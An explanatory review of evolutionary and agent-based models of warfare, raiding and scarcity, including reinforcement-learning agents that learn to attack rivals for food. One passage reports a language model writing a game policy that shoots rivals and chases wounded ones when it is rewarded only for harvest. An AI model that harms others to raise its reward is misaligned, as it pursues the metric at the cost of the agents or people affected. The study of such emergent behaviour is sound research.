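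Lehmann and Feldman also found that these traits could evolve either because males gain mates by replacing the defeated males or because females gain territory by replacing the defeated females. The traits can spread through males even when only the females gain, because those females are often the fighters' relatives. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, found that selection for both traits is stronger when the winners can repopulate the defeated group.

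This importance of relatives is where Lehmann and Feldman disagree with Choi and Bowles, who had said that preferential association with close kin plays no part in their results. Their groups were quite large, individuals migrated at random and members of a group mated at random. But random migration still leaves most individuals in the group where they were born. In a population without war, the average relatedness between members of a group is approximately

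r = (1 − m)² / [N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²]

where N now counts all the members. For Choi and Bowles's groups of 26 and migration rate of 25%, this gives about 5%. That sounds negligible, but a victory benefits 25 other members, and 25 × 0.05 is about 1.2. The benefit to relatives therefore counts for slightly more than the fighter's own share, and together they roughly double the cost a fighter can bear. Choi and Bowles are right that nobody in their model seeks out kin, but Lehmann and Feldman are probably right that kinship matters anyway.

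Lehmann and Feldman assume, for mathematical convenience, that a father's genes determine how belligerent and brave his sons are. This makes fighting evolve more easily, because a father is more willing to risk a son than the son is to risk himself. They estimate that selection for bravery could be half as strong if the sons' own genes determined these traits.

### Raiding for food that others produced

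In these models, winners take over the losers' places in the population. Many raids, including livestock raids in herding societies like those Seltzer modelled, aim to take resources rather than replace the losers. *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favours polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2022) models raids in which winners take a group's food but leave its members alive. Group members have to produce that food, so their willingness to contribute to the common store also evolves, along with belligerence and separate investments in attack and defence.

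Raiding starts to spread when

ωB > c₁

where B is now the value of another group's store, ω is the chance of winning before anyone has invested in fighting, and c₁ is what one fight costs the group. In their main simulation, groups have eight members, and the equations imply a store of about 112 units in the absence of raids. An attack has an even chance of success and costs 18 units, so the expected loot of 56 easily covers it. A group that produces little is not worth raiding, which means that war in this model depends on earlier cooperation.

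What limits raiding is the cost of fighting twice. A group that attacks another may also have to defend its own store in the same round, and Mullon and Lehmann call the total cost of two fights c₂. If c₂ is no more than twice c₁, belligerence increases until every group tries to raid. If it is higher, belligerence settles at a level where the chance that a group suffers a raid in a given round is

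(νB − c₁) / (c₂ − 2c₁)

where ν is the attackers' chance of winning after investments in attack and defence have evolved. The top of this fraction is the expected profit from a raid, and the bottom is the extra cost of fighting on two fronts. It works much like V/C in the Hawk-Dove game. In the main simulation c₂ is 115. The equations give a store of about 87 and a 57% chance of success, so about 40% of groups suffer a raid in each round. The store is nearly a quarter smaller than in a world without raids, because individuals contribute less when raiders may take what they produce.

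Mullon and Lehmann found that, at this point, an individual with above-average belligerence does well if it also invests heavily in attack, while one with below-average belligerence does well if it invests little. In their simulations, the population then split into two types, which they call Hawks and Doves. Hawks tend to raid and invest heavily in attack, while Doves do neither. Both types contribute equally to the store and its defence, so these Doves, unlike those in the Hawk-Dove game, are not defenceless.

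Neither type can eliminate the other. When Hawks are rare, groups with many Hawks mostly raid groups of Doves and often win. When Hawks are common, other Hawks also raid their groups, and the two fights do them a lot of harm, so Doves do better. Most groups contain both types, but by chance some have more Hawks than others, and these differences allow selection to keep both types in the population. When everyone changed groups in each generation, the differences between groups almost disappeared, and so did the division into types.

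Mullon and Lehmann also tried a version with an extra penalty for being good at both fighting and producing food. Hawks then stopped contributing much to the store and lived mainly on raids and their share of what others made, while Doves became the producers. A division between warriors and workers can therefore evolve without a rule that assigns these roles.

Higher relatedness within groups leads to more food production but also to more raiding between groups. When investing in attack takes few resources, the losses from raiding outweigh the extra food, and the average individual ends up with less as relatedness rises.

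### Attack and defence

In Mullon and Lehmann's basic model, individuals invest equally in attack and defence if the two are equally demanding. Lehmann and Feldman assumed, more simply, that bravery helps equally in both. In *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict*, Rusch (2013) objected to models that treat war as the same dilemma for everyone involved, because attackers and defenders face different risks and can gain or lose different things.

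Rusch then built a simulation of ancestral war that separates attack from defence and selfish from altruistic effort. Altruism evolved more readily for defence than for attack. One plausible reason is that defenders have more at stake, and more of it in common. Attackers can choose when to fight and can call off a raid that looks too dangerous, while defenders may lose everything if too few of them resist. The results also changed substantially when agents avoided risks or could deter attackers, and depended on the combination of migration and the brutality of the fighting.

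Some runs ended in a stable state that Rusch had not expected, in which groups regularly stole from each other and the victims tolerated it. Based on the Hawk-Dove game, this could last if resisting would harm the victims more than losing the goods. Thieves who expect no resistance also have no reason to kill. Few deaths in a simulation may therefore mean that groups routinely rob each other without resistance, rather than that they leave each other alone. Rusch left open whether real groups ever live like this.

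### When leaders decide and followers fight

In all these models, a group's decision to attack can reflect its members' traits. In many species, though, a few individuals decide for the rest. *Leaders of war* (Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, 2022) gives each simulated group a leader who alone chooses whether to play Hawk or Dove when two groups meet. If both leaders choose Hawk, the groups fight, and the group with the greater total effort wins.

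Each individual has three genes. One sets how often it would choose Hawk as a leader, and the other two set how much effort it would put into a fight as a leader and as a follower. The losing group suffers a fixed number of deaths, and the winning group usually suffers 15% of that number, so it loses two members at most. Individuals who put in more effort are more likely to die. The winning group also gains six births. In most of the simulations, the leader is twice as likely as any one follower to be the parent of each new member.

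A leader can gain a great deal from this arrangement. Suppose a leader fights with an effort of 0.1 and each of 19 followers fights with an effort of 0.9. If the group loses six members, the leader has about a 4% chance of being one of them, compared with about 31% for each follower. The leader can also expect twice a follower's reward for victory.

An earlier model by Johnstone and colleagues predicted that leaders in this position would start more fights, even fights that harm their followers. Johnstone and colleagues supported the prediction with data on banded mongooses, whose dominant females appear to lead males into violent encounters with other groups and use the encounters to mate with outside males. Followers in that model had no choice about fighting. Sankey and colleagues set out to generalise the model and let followers' effort evolve, and found that the outcome depended on group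 size. In small groups, everyone fought hard. In larger groups, leaders left the fighting to willing followers, which the researchers call "exploitative" leadership. In the largest groups, followers held back and "heroic" leaders did more of the fighting themselves.

The change makes sense because a leader's effort is more likely to decide a battle when followers hold back. When all the followers fight hard, the leader's contribution rarely matters, so the leader does better by staying safe. Higher migration and deadlier defeats shifted the population in the same direction as larger groups, while more frequent meetings between groups had the opposite effect.

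Leaders chose Hawk less often when followers made less effort. Across 150 simulations with different penalties for defeat, the correlation between followers' effort and leaders' aggression was 0.999. But a high penalty discourages both, so the correlation doesn't show that reluctant followers restrain their leaders. Sankey and colleagues therefore held the penalty constant and compared conditions that favoured high or low effort by followers. Aggression still rose and fell with effort, but the conditions differed in group size, migration, the frequency of meetings and the leader's share of births, any of which might affect leaders directly. Fixing the followers' effort at different levels would be a cleaner test.

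Contrary to the prediction, human leaders contribute less to the fighting in larger groups. Sankey and colleagues suggest that coercion may be the reason. A leader who can punish deserters fits the model by Johnstone and colleagues, in which followers have to fight.

### How much depends on assumptions about the past?

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the number of war deaths is a result, not an assumption. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate estimated from archaeology and studies of small-scale societies. Parochial altruism could therefore persist with much less war than those estimates suggest. This is a good reply to the possible objection that these models produce war only because the modellers assumed high rates of ancestral conflict and low rates of migration, but it addresses only the assumption about conflict.

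This reply depends partly on how the killing is distributed. Choi and Bowles think that most ancestral conflict consisted of intermittent clashes with occasional casualties, but in their simulation everyone in the losing group dies if the winners' share of fighters is at least 40 percentage points higher than the losers'. One round of the simulation represents a generation, so we can read such a defeat as the total effect of many small clashes. But the model still requires those clashes to end with one group taking over another's land, which is a stronger assumption than a certain number of deaths.

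The modellers mostly agree that the objection about migration matters. Choi and Bowles set the migration rate at 25%, based on the movements of living hunter-gatherers, and found that higher rates and larger groups reduced both parochial altruism and war. Lehmann and Feldman reply that selection can still be substantial in groups of 50 males and 50 females, but their main example assumes that only 10% of individuals migrate. Mullon and Lehmann conclude that these models apply mainly to small societies with limited movement between groups. They cite Dyble's 2021 simulations, in which the evolution of altruism through war was highly sensitive to population structure and to the death rates of fighters and civilians.

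Cultural learning may weaken the effect of group size. Lehmann and Feldman argue that if individuals learn belligerence and bravery from others in their group instead of inheriting them genetically, members can remain similar to each other even when the group is large. War could then favour these traits in large societies too, but only under particular assumptions about who learns from whom.

None of these calculations shows that humans evolved this way. Choi and Bowles say that there is no evidence for the genes in their model. According to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner, 2020), the evidence that altruism within groups and hostility between them go together in real societies is mixed. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues still considered it unclear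 whether the models describe real human preferences, and developed psychological measures to test them in five studies with 1,121 participants. The models also do not extend easily to modern war. In *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), a news article on Phys.org, Lehmann said that his study with Feldman did not help explain wars between states, for which economists and political scientists have other theories.

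## Do learning agents fight when only food is rewarded?

In the models of war, fighters become common over many generations because their groups or relatives leave more offspring. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to fight within one training run, without reproducing. It does so if it collects more food while the rival it attacked cannot compete, and the training algorithm attributes the gain to the attack.

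### How training credits an attack

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every apple and nothing for hitting a rival. Q-learning, the method behind most of these experiments, can still teach it to attack, because the method estimates what each action eventually leads to as well as what it earns at once. The estimate Q(s, a) is the future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and does its best from then on. After every step, the algorithm moves this estimate a little way towards

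r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next situation)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose two hits remove a rival for a while, and an agent has learned to expect 10 points from a position where the rival is gone and 6 from a similar one where it is still there. The second hit earns no reward itself, so with γ = 0.99 its estimated value moves towards 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The estimate for a step that earns no apple and leaves the rival in place moves towards 0.99 × 6 = 5.9. The first hit removes nobody, but it leads to a position where the next hit is worth 9.9, so its estimate moves towards 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.8. In this way, the value of the apples spreads back to the shots that made them available.

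A low discount factor weakens the link between a hit and the apples collected later. An apple collected 25 steps after a hit counts for 0.78 of an apple at γ = 0.99, but for only 0.07 at γ = 0.9. The agent also has to hit a rival and then collect apples by chance before it can learn from the sequence, which is why it acts mostly at random early in training. It can learn this without any concept of a rival, because each agent treats the others as part of the environment. A rival matters only because apples disappear faster when it is around.

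### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put two learning agents into Gathering, a game where only apples earn points and each apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps with different settings for the two delays, and measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play.

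Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

Longer removal times lead to more fighting in Gathering, the opposite of what the Hawk-Dove game would suggest, where more harmful fights lead to less fighting. Leibo and colleagues call removal time the "cost" of conflict, but a longer removal is only worse for the victim. It benefits the shooter, which has the apples to itself for longer.

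The firing rate is a rough measure. Even at the end of training, agents chose at random among their eight actions one time in ten, so an agent that had learned never to fire would still fire on about 1.25% of steps. The rate also includes misses and doesn't account for whether the rival was in view.

The researchers matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and recorded the rewards to see what incentives the agents faced. Most of the cases that counted as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither were aggressive. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got. Agents could therefore learn to shoot because they gained from it or because they did worse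 when only the other agent shot.

When the agents in Gathering are peaceful, they are only leaving each other alone. Payne wrote in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* that they "cooperated happily" when apples were plentiful, but an agent doesn't need another's help to collect an apple.

In Wolfpack, the companion game, cooperation does require both agents. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is higher if both are there. Capturing the prey is the task, so the hunting isn't emergent violence. The uncooperative choice is to capture it alone. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

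Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Fewer |
| Larger neural network | More | Fewer |

In Gathering, more patient agents probably fired more because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because they couldn't pick apples fast enough to benefit from removing a rival. Extra experience improved agents' dodging more than their aim.

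The results for network size are the most useful, because a larger network had opposite effects in two games with similar payoffs. Collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent does, but hitting a moving rival does, so a larger network helped with shooting. In Wolfpack, the difficult part is arriving together, so a larger network helped with that. More capable agents were therefore better at whichever behaviour was harder to learn, rather than more aggressive in general.

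Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, also used Gathering, with ten agents, but had a language model write the policy as a Python program. The model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised the program three times using feedback on its performance. When the feedback was only the average reward per agent, one resulting program gave each agent a strip of the map but also made it shoot rivals at close range and chase wounded ones. When the feedback also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the model wrote a program that assigned each agent the cells it could reach first, and no agent fired.

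This result probably doesn't replicate fighting for food, because all ten agents ran the same program and the model's task was to raise their average reward. Taking apples from another agent can't raise the average, and every shot uses up a step. The combat code more likely came from what the model had learned in training, or from a prompt that called the game a social dilemma, described the beam as a way to remove rivals and supplied a function for finding targets. The peaceful result may also have come from the wording the model was given, because the extra feedback described higher peace as "less aggression". The extra feedback made almost no difference to the harvest. Claude's programs collected an average of 3.47 apples per step without it and 3.53 with it, and Gemini's collected 4.58 and 4.59.

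### When removing rivals saves the apples

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but in the game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents can wipe them out. An empty spot with five or more apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts after about 1,000 steps. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty.

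An agent on its own learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Groups went through three phases:

1. In the "naïvety" phase, which lasted about 900 games, agents wandered around and picked apples when they came across them. They found no benefit in the beam and learned not to use it.
2. In the "tragedy" phase, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
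3. In the "maturity" phase, which began after about 1,500 games, agents discovered that removing a rival from a nearly bare patch left more for themselves. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce too. Fighting increased steadily, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because agents removed from the game can't pick apples. If each of twelve agents spends a quarter of its time removed, an average of nine are harvesting, and the apples have time to grow back. When the researchers took the beam away, groups usually exhausted their apples before the game ended. Each agent fired only because doing so had increased its own harvest, not to protect the supply.

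The order of these phases also matters for interpreting other experiments, because researchers who stopped after 900 games would have concluded that these agents learn to be peaceful.

Too much fighting, however, reduced the group's harvest. Late in training, agents that tagged others earned more than agents that didn't, regardless of how many of each there were, so the stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not tag. Some tagging still helped the group, because removing agents protected the apples.

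The beam also let agents control territory. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and drove them out. It harvested its patch sustainably while they exhausted the rest of the map, and it ended up with more apples than they did. This helps explain the fighting in maturity, because an agent that can keep others out has a reason to leave some apples for later.

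Perolat and colleagues then gave everyone the beam and changed the walls. They compared three maps with the same apples in the same places:

| Map | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each patch has one entrance | Some agents collected much more than others, and the first to learn to guard a patch had an advantage for a time |
| Each patch has three entrances | Learning first gave no lasting advantage |
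| No inner walls | Learning first gave no lasting advantage |

An agent can guard a single entrance by pointing the beam at it, but when there are three, rivals can come in behind the agent. On a fourth map, where patches had single entrances and one patch was richer than the others, the early leader kept its advantage throughout training. The walls therefore affected who could own a patch. However, the comparison was about how equally agents shared the harvest, so it doesn't show whether easily guarded patches led to more or less shooting.

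Far more capable agents still exhaust a shared supply. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), eight recent language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, played a version of this game with hidden rules about which apples were worth most and how fast they grew back. Teams of five copies of one model played five rounds of up to 400 steps each and kept notes between rounds. Every team eventually ran out of apples, even though the strongest model explicitly discussed the dilemma in its notes. But these teams had far less practice than Perolat's agents, whose harvest began to recover only after 1,500 games.

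### A task in which killing costs points

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) presented *MAgent*, software that could run up to a million learning agents at once. In one of its demonstrations, also called Gathering, agents competed for limited food. After training, they rushed to the food, and when two came close, they tried to kill each other. The researchers did not report how often this happened or how it varied between runs.

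The exact rewards appear in Farama Foundation's *Gather*, the documentation for a maintained version of the task. They may differ from those in the original demonstration:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Making an attack | −0.1 |
| Attacking food | +0.5 |
| Eating food | +5 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Hitting or killing another agent | 0 |

An agent therefore loses 0.1 points when it attacks another agent, and any benefit has to come later. An agent has to attack a piece of food five times before eating it. If the attack penalty applies to those attacks too, each piece is worth 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 5 = 7 points, far more than the penalty for killing a competitor. An agent may also gain by attacking first, because a single hit from a competitor would kill it.

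These rewards could also lead agents to kill each other by mistake. Agents use the same kind of action to attack food and each other, and training immediately rewards them for attacking food. An agent that has learned to attack whatever is next to it may therefore kill a neighbour, especially when several agents crowd around one piece of food. Comparing how often agents attack each other when food is present with how often they do so when two meet in an empty area would help show how many killings benefit the killer. The documentation predicts that agents will spare each other until food is scarce, but it gives no measurements.

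Other tasks built on the same software reward fighting directly, so we can't learn from them whether it emerges on its own. The Farama Foundation version of Battle gives 0.2 points for hitting an opponent. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a "jungle" task in which attacking another agent brings a larger reward than eating. Agents also don't always fight much when the benefit of fighting is delayed. In the tribal world of *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025), agents could stun a rival and make it drop the brick it was carrying, but they fought too little for the designer's purposes until winning a fight was itself rewarded.

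### Rewards for shared genes

An agent rewarded only for its own food has no reason to treat a sibling differently from a stranger. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) instead rewarded agents for the survival of their genes. At each step, an agent's reward is its kinship (the share of genes two agents have in common) summed over all living agents, including itself. Its final reward, given at death, is an estimate of how well its genes will do afterwards.

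In the simpler of the two worlds, five founders each carry a different gene, and every child is an exact copy of its parent. Agents eat one unit of food per step, can see how closely related their neighbours are, and can attack an agent in the next cell. If the victim dies, the attacker gets half of its food. An agent with four living relatives and ten strangers around it earns 5 points per step, one for itself and one for each relative. Killing a relative lowers this to 4, while killing a stranger leaves it at 5, and the stolen food may support a child that raises it to 6.

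Abrantes and colleagues divided the training into four eras. Agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and violence within families peaked because relatives met more often. They then learned to recognise kin and attack selectively, and lived longer than in any other era. In the last era, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. This passed half of their food to agents that could still have children, so the population grew even though average life spans fell.

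Many of these late killings benefited the victim's family, and the victim did not resist. The families had found a way to pass on food, so counting these killings as violence would wrongly suggest that the families had become more hostile to each other or to their own members.

The agents' kindness to relatives is much less of a discovery than their killing of strangers, because the reward formula lowers an agent's reward when a relative dies. Training only had to connect that loss to the kinship the agents could see. Turchin and Burtsev's ravens, by contrast, came to spare their kin without any reward for it. The attacks on strangers meet the definition of emergent violence better, because agents get no reward for a stranger's death and benefit only from its food.

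Real relatives usually share some but not all of their genes. In the second world, agents had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take 33 values. To mate, two agents had to stand next to each other, which also put them within reach of an attack. They appeared to solve this by gathering in one part of the map when they were fertile. But Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, argue that these results don't clearly show agents forming relationships more complex than being on the same team.

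Rosseau and colleagues use a related reward. Each agent receives its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes the two have in common. Helping therefore increases an agent's reward when hb > c, where b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. This is the kin-selection rule with h in place of r. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, helping an agent that shares three-quarters of the helper's genes changes the helper's reward by 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5, while helping one that shares a quarter changes it by −0.5.

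Their experiments supported this. In one, 64 agents, each with a different set of six genes, played a prisoner's dilemma against all the others and learned a separate response to each opponent. They cooperated with opponents whose relatedness to them was above the predicted level and defected against the rest. With ordinary rewards, they all defected. In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, but they cooperated more when most of their games were against close relatives.

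Under the same reward, an agent also benefits from robbing another when g > hd, where g is the robber's gain, d is the victim's loss and h is the fraction of genes they share. If the robber gains 5 units and the victim loses 10, so that half the loss is wasted, the robber benefits only when the victim shares less than half of its genes. If nothing is wasted, it benefits from robbing anyone except an identical copy, so waste can protect distant relatives whom shared genes alone would not.

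This allows for conflicts without clear teams. Rosseau and colleagues imagine three types of agent. A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that only agents sharing more than half their genes cooperate, B and C may attack each other while A cooperates with both. A might mediate between them, or join one to wipe out the other. These are predictions for future tests in Neural MMO, a game world with food, water and combat. The agents in the 2025 experiments could refuse to cooperate but could not attack.

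In both projects, a fixed formula determines how much an agent values others. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let the reward evolve, including how much prey gained or lost from seeing one another. In some runs, prey evolved to find the sight of other prey rewarding, which encouraged them to group. Less food made the evolved social rewards more negative. An agent with a negative social reward has a reason to avoid its own kind, but it can move away instead of fighting.

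## Does scarcity cause the fighting?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, less food made other prey less rewarding to see, and in Gathering, agents fired more when apples grew back slowly. Both results fit the common claim that scarcity causes violence, but a shortage changes several things at once. It can make a meal more valuable to a hungry agent, but it also leaves less food to win and, over time, fewer agents who might fight.

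### When an attack pays

The following example is only an illustration and doesn't come from any study. Two agents share a patch where r units of food grow back at each step. They split the food equally, and neither can eat more than 1 unit per step. One of them considers attacking the other. The attack takes two steps, during which the attacker doesn't eat. It also costs 1 unit of food, and it removes the rival for 25 steps. Writing min(1, r) for the smaller of 1 and r, the attacker's net gain is

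25 × [min(1, r) − min(1, r/2)] − 2 × min(1, r/2) − 1

| Food regrown per step (r) | Eaten per step when sharing | Eaten per step when alone | Net gain from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

An attack benefits the attacker only when r is between about 0.09 and 1.78, and the benefit is greatest when there is exactly enough food for one agent. Below 0.09, the rival's share is too small to make up for the food used in the attack. Above 1.78, the attacker is already eating nearly as much as it can. Whether a shortage leads to fighting therefore depends on how much food there was before. A fall from 2 units to 1 makes an attack worthwhile, but after a fall from 1 to 0.05, an attack would use more food than it gains.

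The biggest omission is retaliation. If the rival attacks as soon as it returns, and the two go on taking turns, each has the patch to itself half of the time. With r = 1, an agent eats 25 units in 50 steps, the same as it would by sharing, and is worse off once its attacks are counted. With r = 1.5, it eats 25 units, when sharing would have given it 37.5. The gains in the table disappear, although an agent would do even worse if only its rival attacked.

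The example also treats every unit of food as equally valuable, which is wrong for an agent close to starvation. Suppose each agent needs 0.04 units per step to stay alive. With r = 0.05, both starve if they share, but either could live there alone. Removing the rival for 25 steps doesn't help, because the attacker loses more by attacking than it gains. If it killed the rival, it would recover what it lost by attacking after about 42 steps, as long as it had enough food in reserve to last that long.

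Finally, this calculation assumes only two agents. If five share a patch with r = 1, each gets less food, but removing one rival raises each remaining agent's share only from 0.2 to 0.25. Most of the benefit goes to the other three, so the attacker gains 1.25 units over 25 steps, less than the 1.4 it loses by attacking.

### Smaller prizes and hungrier fighters

In the Hawk-Dove game, scarcity leads to more fighting only if it raises V, the value of the prize. Hunger can raise V, because a starving animal gains more from the same meal. But a poor environment may offer smaller meals, which lowers V. Studies that report an effect of "scarcity" may therefore have changed V in opposite directions.

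Chassy, Cole and Brennan (2024), in *Evolution of confrontation and cooperation in simple organisms*, varied the size of the prize directly. They evolved 1,000 organisms for 500 cycles in each of 10,000 environments, which covered every combination of a reward from 1 to 100 and a punishment for fighting from 1 to 100. Organisms met in random pairs, and their genes determined how likely they were to confront the other rather than cooperate. Mutated copies of the healthiest 10% replaced most of those that died. The evolved baseline tendency to confront was roughly

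0.367 + 0.0027 × reward − 0.0018 × punishment

With a punishment of 50, raising the reward from 10 to 90 increases the tendency to confront from 30% to 52%. With a reward of 50, raising the punishment from 10 to 90 reduces it from 49% to 34%. Both changes are in the direction the Hawk-Dove formula predicts, and they suggest that organisms fight less when there is less to win. The published decision rule has an organism cooperate when a random number falls below its probability of confronting, which would reverse the result, but this is presumably a slip.

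Chassy and colleagues also found less confrontation in environments they call "extreme", which they interpret as an adaptation to scarcity. They define an environment as extreme if the expected payoff is negative when organisms confront each other half of the time. According to their formulas, this happens whenever the punishment is more than four times the reward. A reward of 20 with a punishment of 90 is extreme, while a reward of 5 with a punishment of 10 counts as abundant. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of food scarcity, because "extreme" describes how dangerous fighting is relative to the reward.

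### Resources worth guarding

Behavioural ecologists use the idea of economic defendability to predict when animals will fight over a resource. Animals should defend a resource if they gain more from exclusive use than they lose by defending it.

Suppose groups in an area split the food equally if nobody guards it. A group can guard one place and still share the food elsewhere, but guarding uses up 3 units of its food per day for every rival group it has to keep out. The table, another made-up illustration, shows how much food the group ends up with per day.

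| Daily food supply | Rival groups | Without guarding | With guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units at one spring | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 units at one spring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 unit at each of ten places | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 units at one of ten places, chosen at random each day | 1 | 5 | 2.5 on average |
| 10 units at one spring | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Guarding is worthwhile only in the top row, and each of the other rows changes one condition. When the total supply is smaller, the spring provides too little to justify guarding it. When food is spread out, guarding one place secures too little of it. When food is concentrated but unpredictable, the guards are usually in the wrong place. Crowding reduces what a group gets by sharing, which makes exclusive use more attractive, but it also increases the number of intruders. "Scarcity" can refer to the total supply, the distance between places with food, or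 the number of competitors, which don't all have the same effect.

This logic fits two earlier results. The bourgeois strategy in Turchin and Burtsev's world took over only where a cell could feed a resident, and Perolat and colleagues' agents could hold a patch only if the patch had a single entrance. *A Multilevel Selection Model of the Co-evolution of Cooperation and Inter-group Conflict* (Seltzer, 2017) applies the same logic to groups of animals. Buffalo and gelada baboons graze on poor food that grows everywhere, and they live in large herds with little coordination. Rich food in a few places may favour groups that can defend or attack a location together.

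To test the effect of clustering alone, researchers have to keep the total supply of resources constant. Witkowski and Nitschke (2018), in *The Dynamics of Cooperation versus Competition*, did this with 1,000 foraging agents and 10,000 units of resources, divided among either 100 or 1,000 patches. The output of neural networks, from 0 (nothing) to 1, determined how much of their harvest the agents shared with others nearby. With 100 patches, the population split into a more cooperative group on the rich patches (average output 0.62) and a more competitive group on the poorer ones (0.35). The population did not split when there were 1,000 patches.

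The stingier agents lived where food was scarcer, which fits the common claim. But these agents could not attack, so "competition" here means only that they kept food to themselves. They also moved at random, so they could not stay at a patch to guard it. Witkowski and Nitschke call their results preliminary, and the results show only that clustering can produce different behaviour in different places.

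Scarcity may also change what agents take from each other. In the agent-based model of *Why might climate change not cause conflict?*, scarcity was more likely to lead agents to seize each other's products than to seize resources. One possible reason is that finished goods are already concentrated in one place.

### Drought and conflict between herders

The models closest to the common claim simulate herders in dry parts of Africa. *Collective Violence in Darfur*, by Kuznar and Sedlmeyer (2005), models realistic geography and farming, the food needs of people and livestock, and a simple trading economy. According to Seltzer, they found that drought can lead to lasting violence and a breakdown in trade between tribes. Losing trade removes a peaceful way of getting food. However, Kuznar and Sedlmeyer already thought that the conflict in Darfur had grown out of local disputes over resources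 after an ecological crisis, and their model shows only that drought could have had this effect.

*Modeling Survival and Conflict in East Africa* (Kennedy, Gulden and colleagues, 2015) used regional environmental data to simulate two herding clans, and private landholders who farm, over 100 years. According to Seltzer, a 2010 paper by Kennedy's team found that greater scarcity favours domination by a single group. This need not mean more violence in the long run, because fighting between the clans ends once one has driven out the other.

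Seltzer's own model, published in 2019, has two resources. Pasture grows everywhere, but water is available only at wells. Rain replenishes both and varies with seasons and droughts. Herders belong to tribes, and at each step they look for pasture and water in their own cell and the eight around it. If members of two tribes end up in the same cell, each tribe compares how healthy it expects its herds to be if it shares with how healthy it expects them to be if it fights. If either tribe expects to do better by fighting, they fight for everything in the cell.

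As a simplified example of this rule, suppose each tribe's herds in a cell need 5 units of water, and the stronger tribe has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight. If the well holds 10 units, sharing satisfies both tribes, while a fight could leave the stronger tribe with nothing, so it shares. If the well holds 5 units, sharing meets half of the stronger tribe's needs, while a fight meets two-thirds of them on average, so it fights. It would fight even over a single unit, because the calculation leaves out the risk of death and any food used up by fighting. This rule therefore has no lower limit, unlike the earlier example, where attacking stopped being worthwhile when there was very little food.

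Seltzer therefore wrote a link between scarcity and fighting into the decision rule. The evolving trait is how much herders cooperate with their own tribe, and this cooperation also makes the tribe stronger in battle. The simulation can still show how much the built-in link matters once herders move around, breed and die.

Seltzer started the simulation five million times with random settings, but herders survived for 10,000 time periods in only 18,235 runs, or about 0.4%. He analysed only these runs, so the harshest worlds are missing from the results. The coefficients in his main regression imply the following changes in the number of conflicts per time period, with the other factors held constant:

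| Change | Effect on conflicts per period |
|---|---|
| 434 more herders (one standard deviation) | About 250 more |
| 10 more tribes (one standard deviation) | About 25 more |
| Wells in 5% of cells instead of 20% | About 44 more |
| Lowest average rainfall instead of highest | About 23 fewer |
| More frequent or severe droughts | No clear effect |

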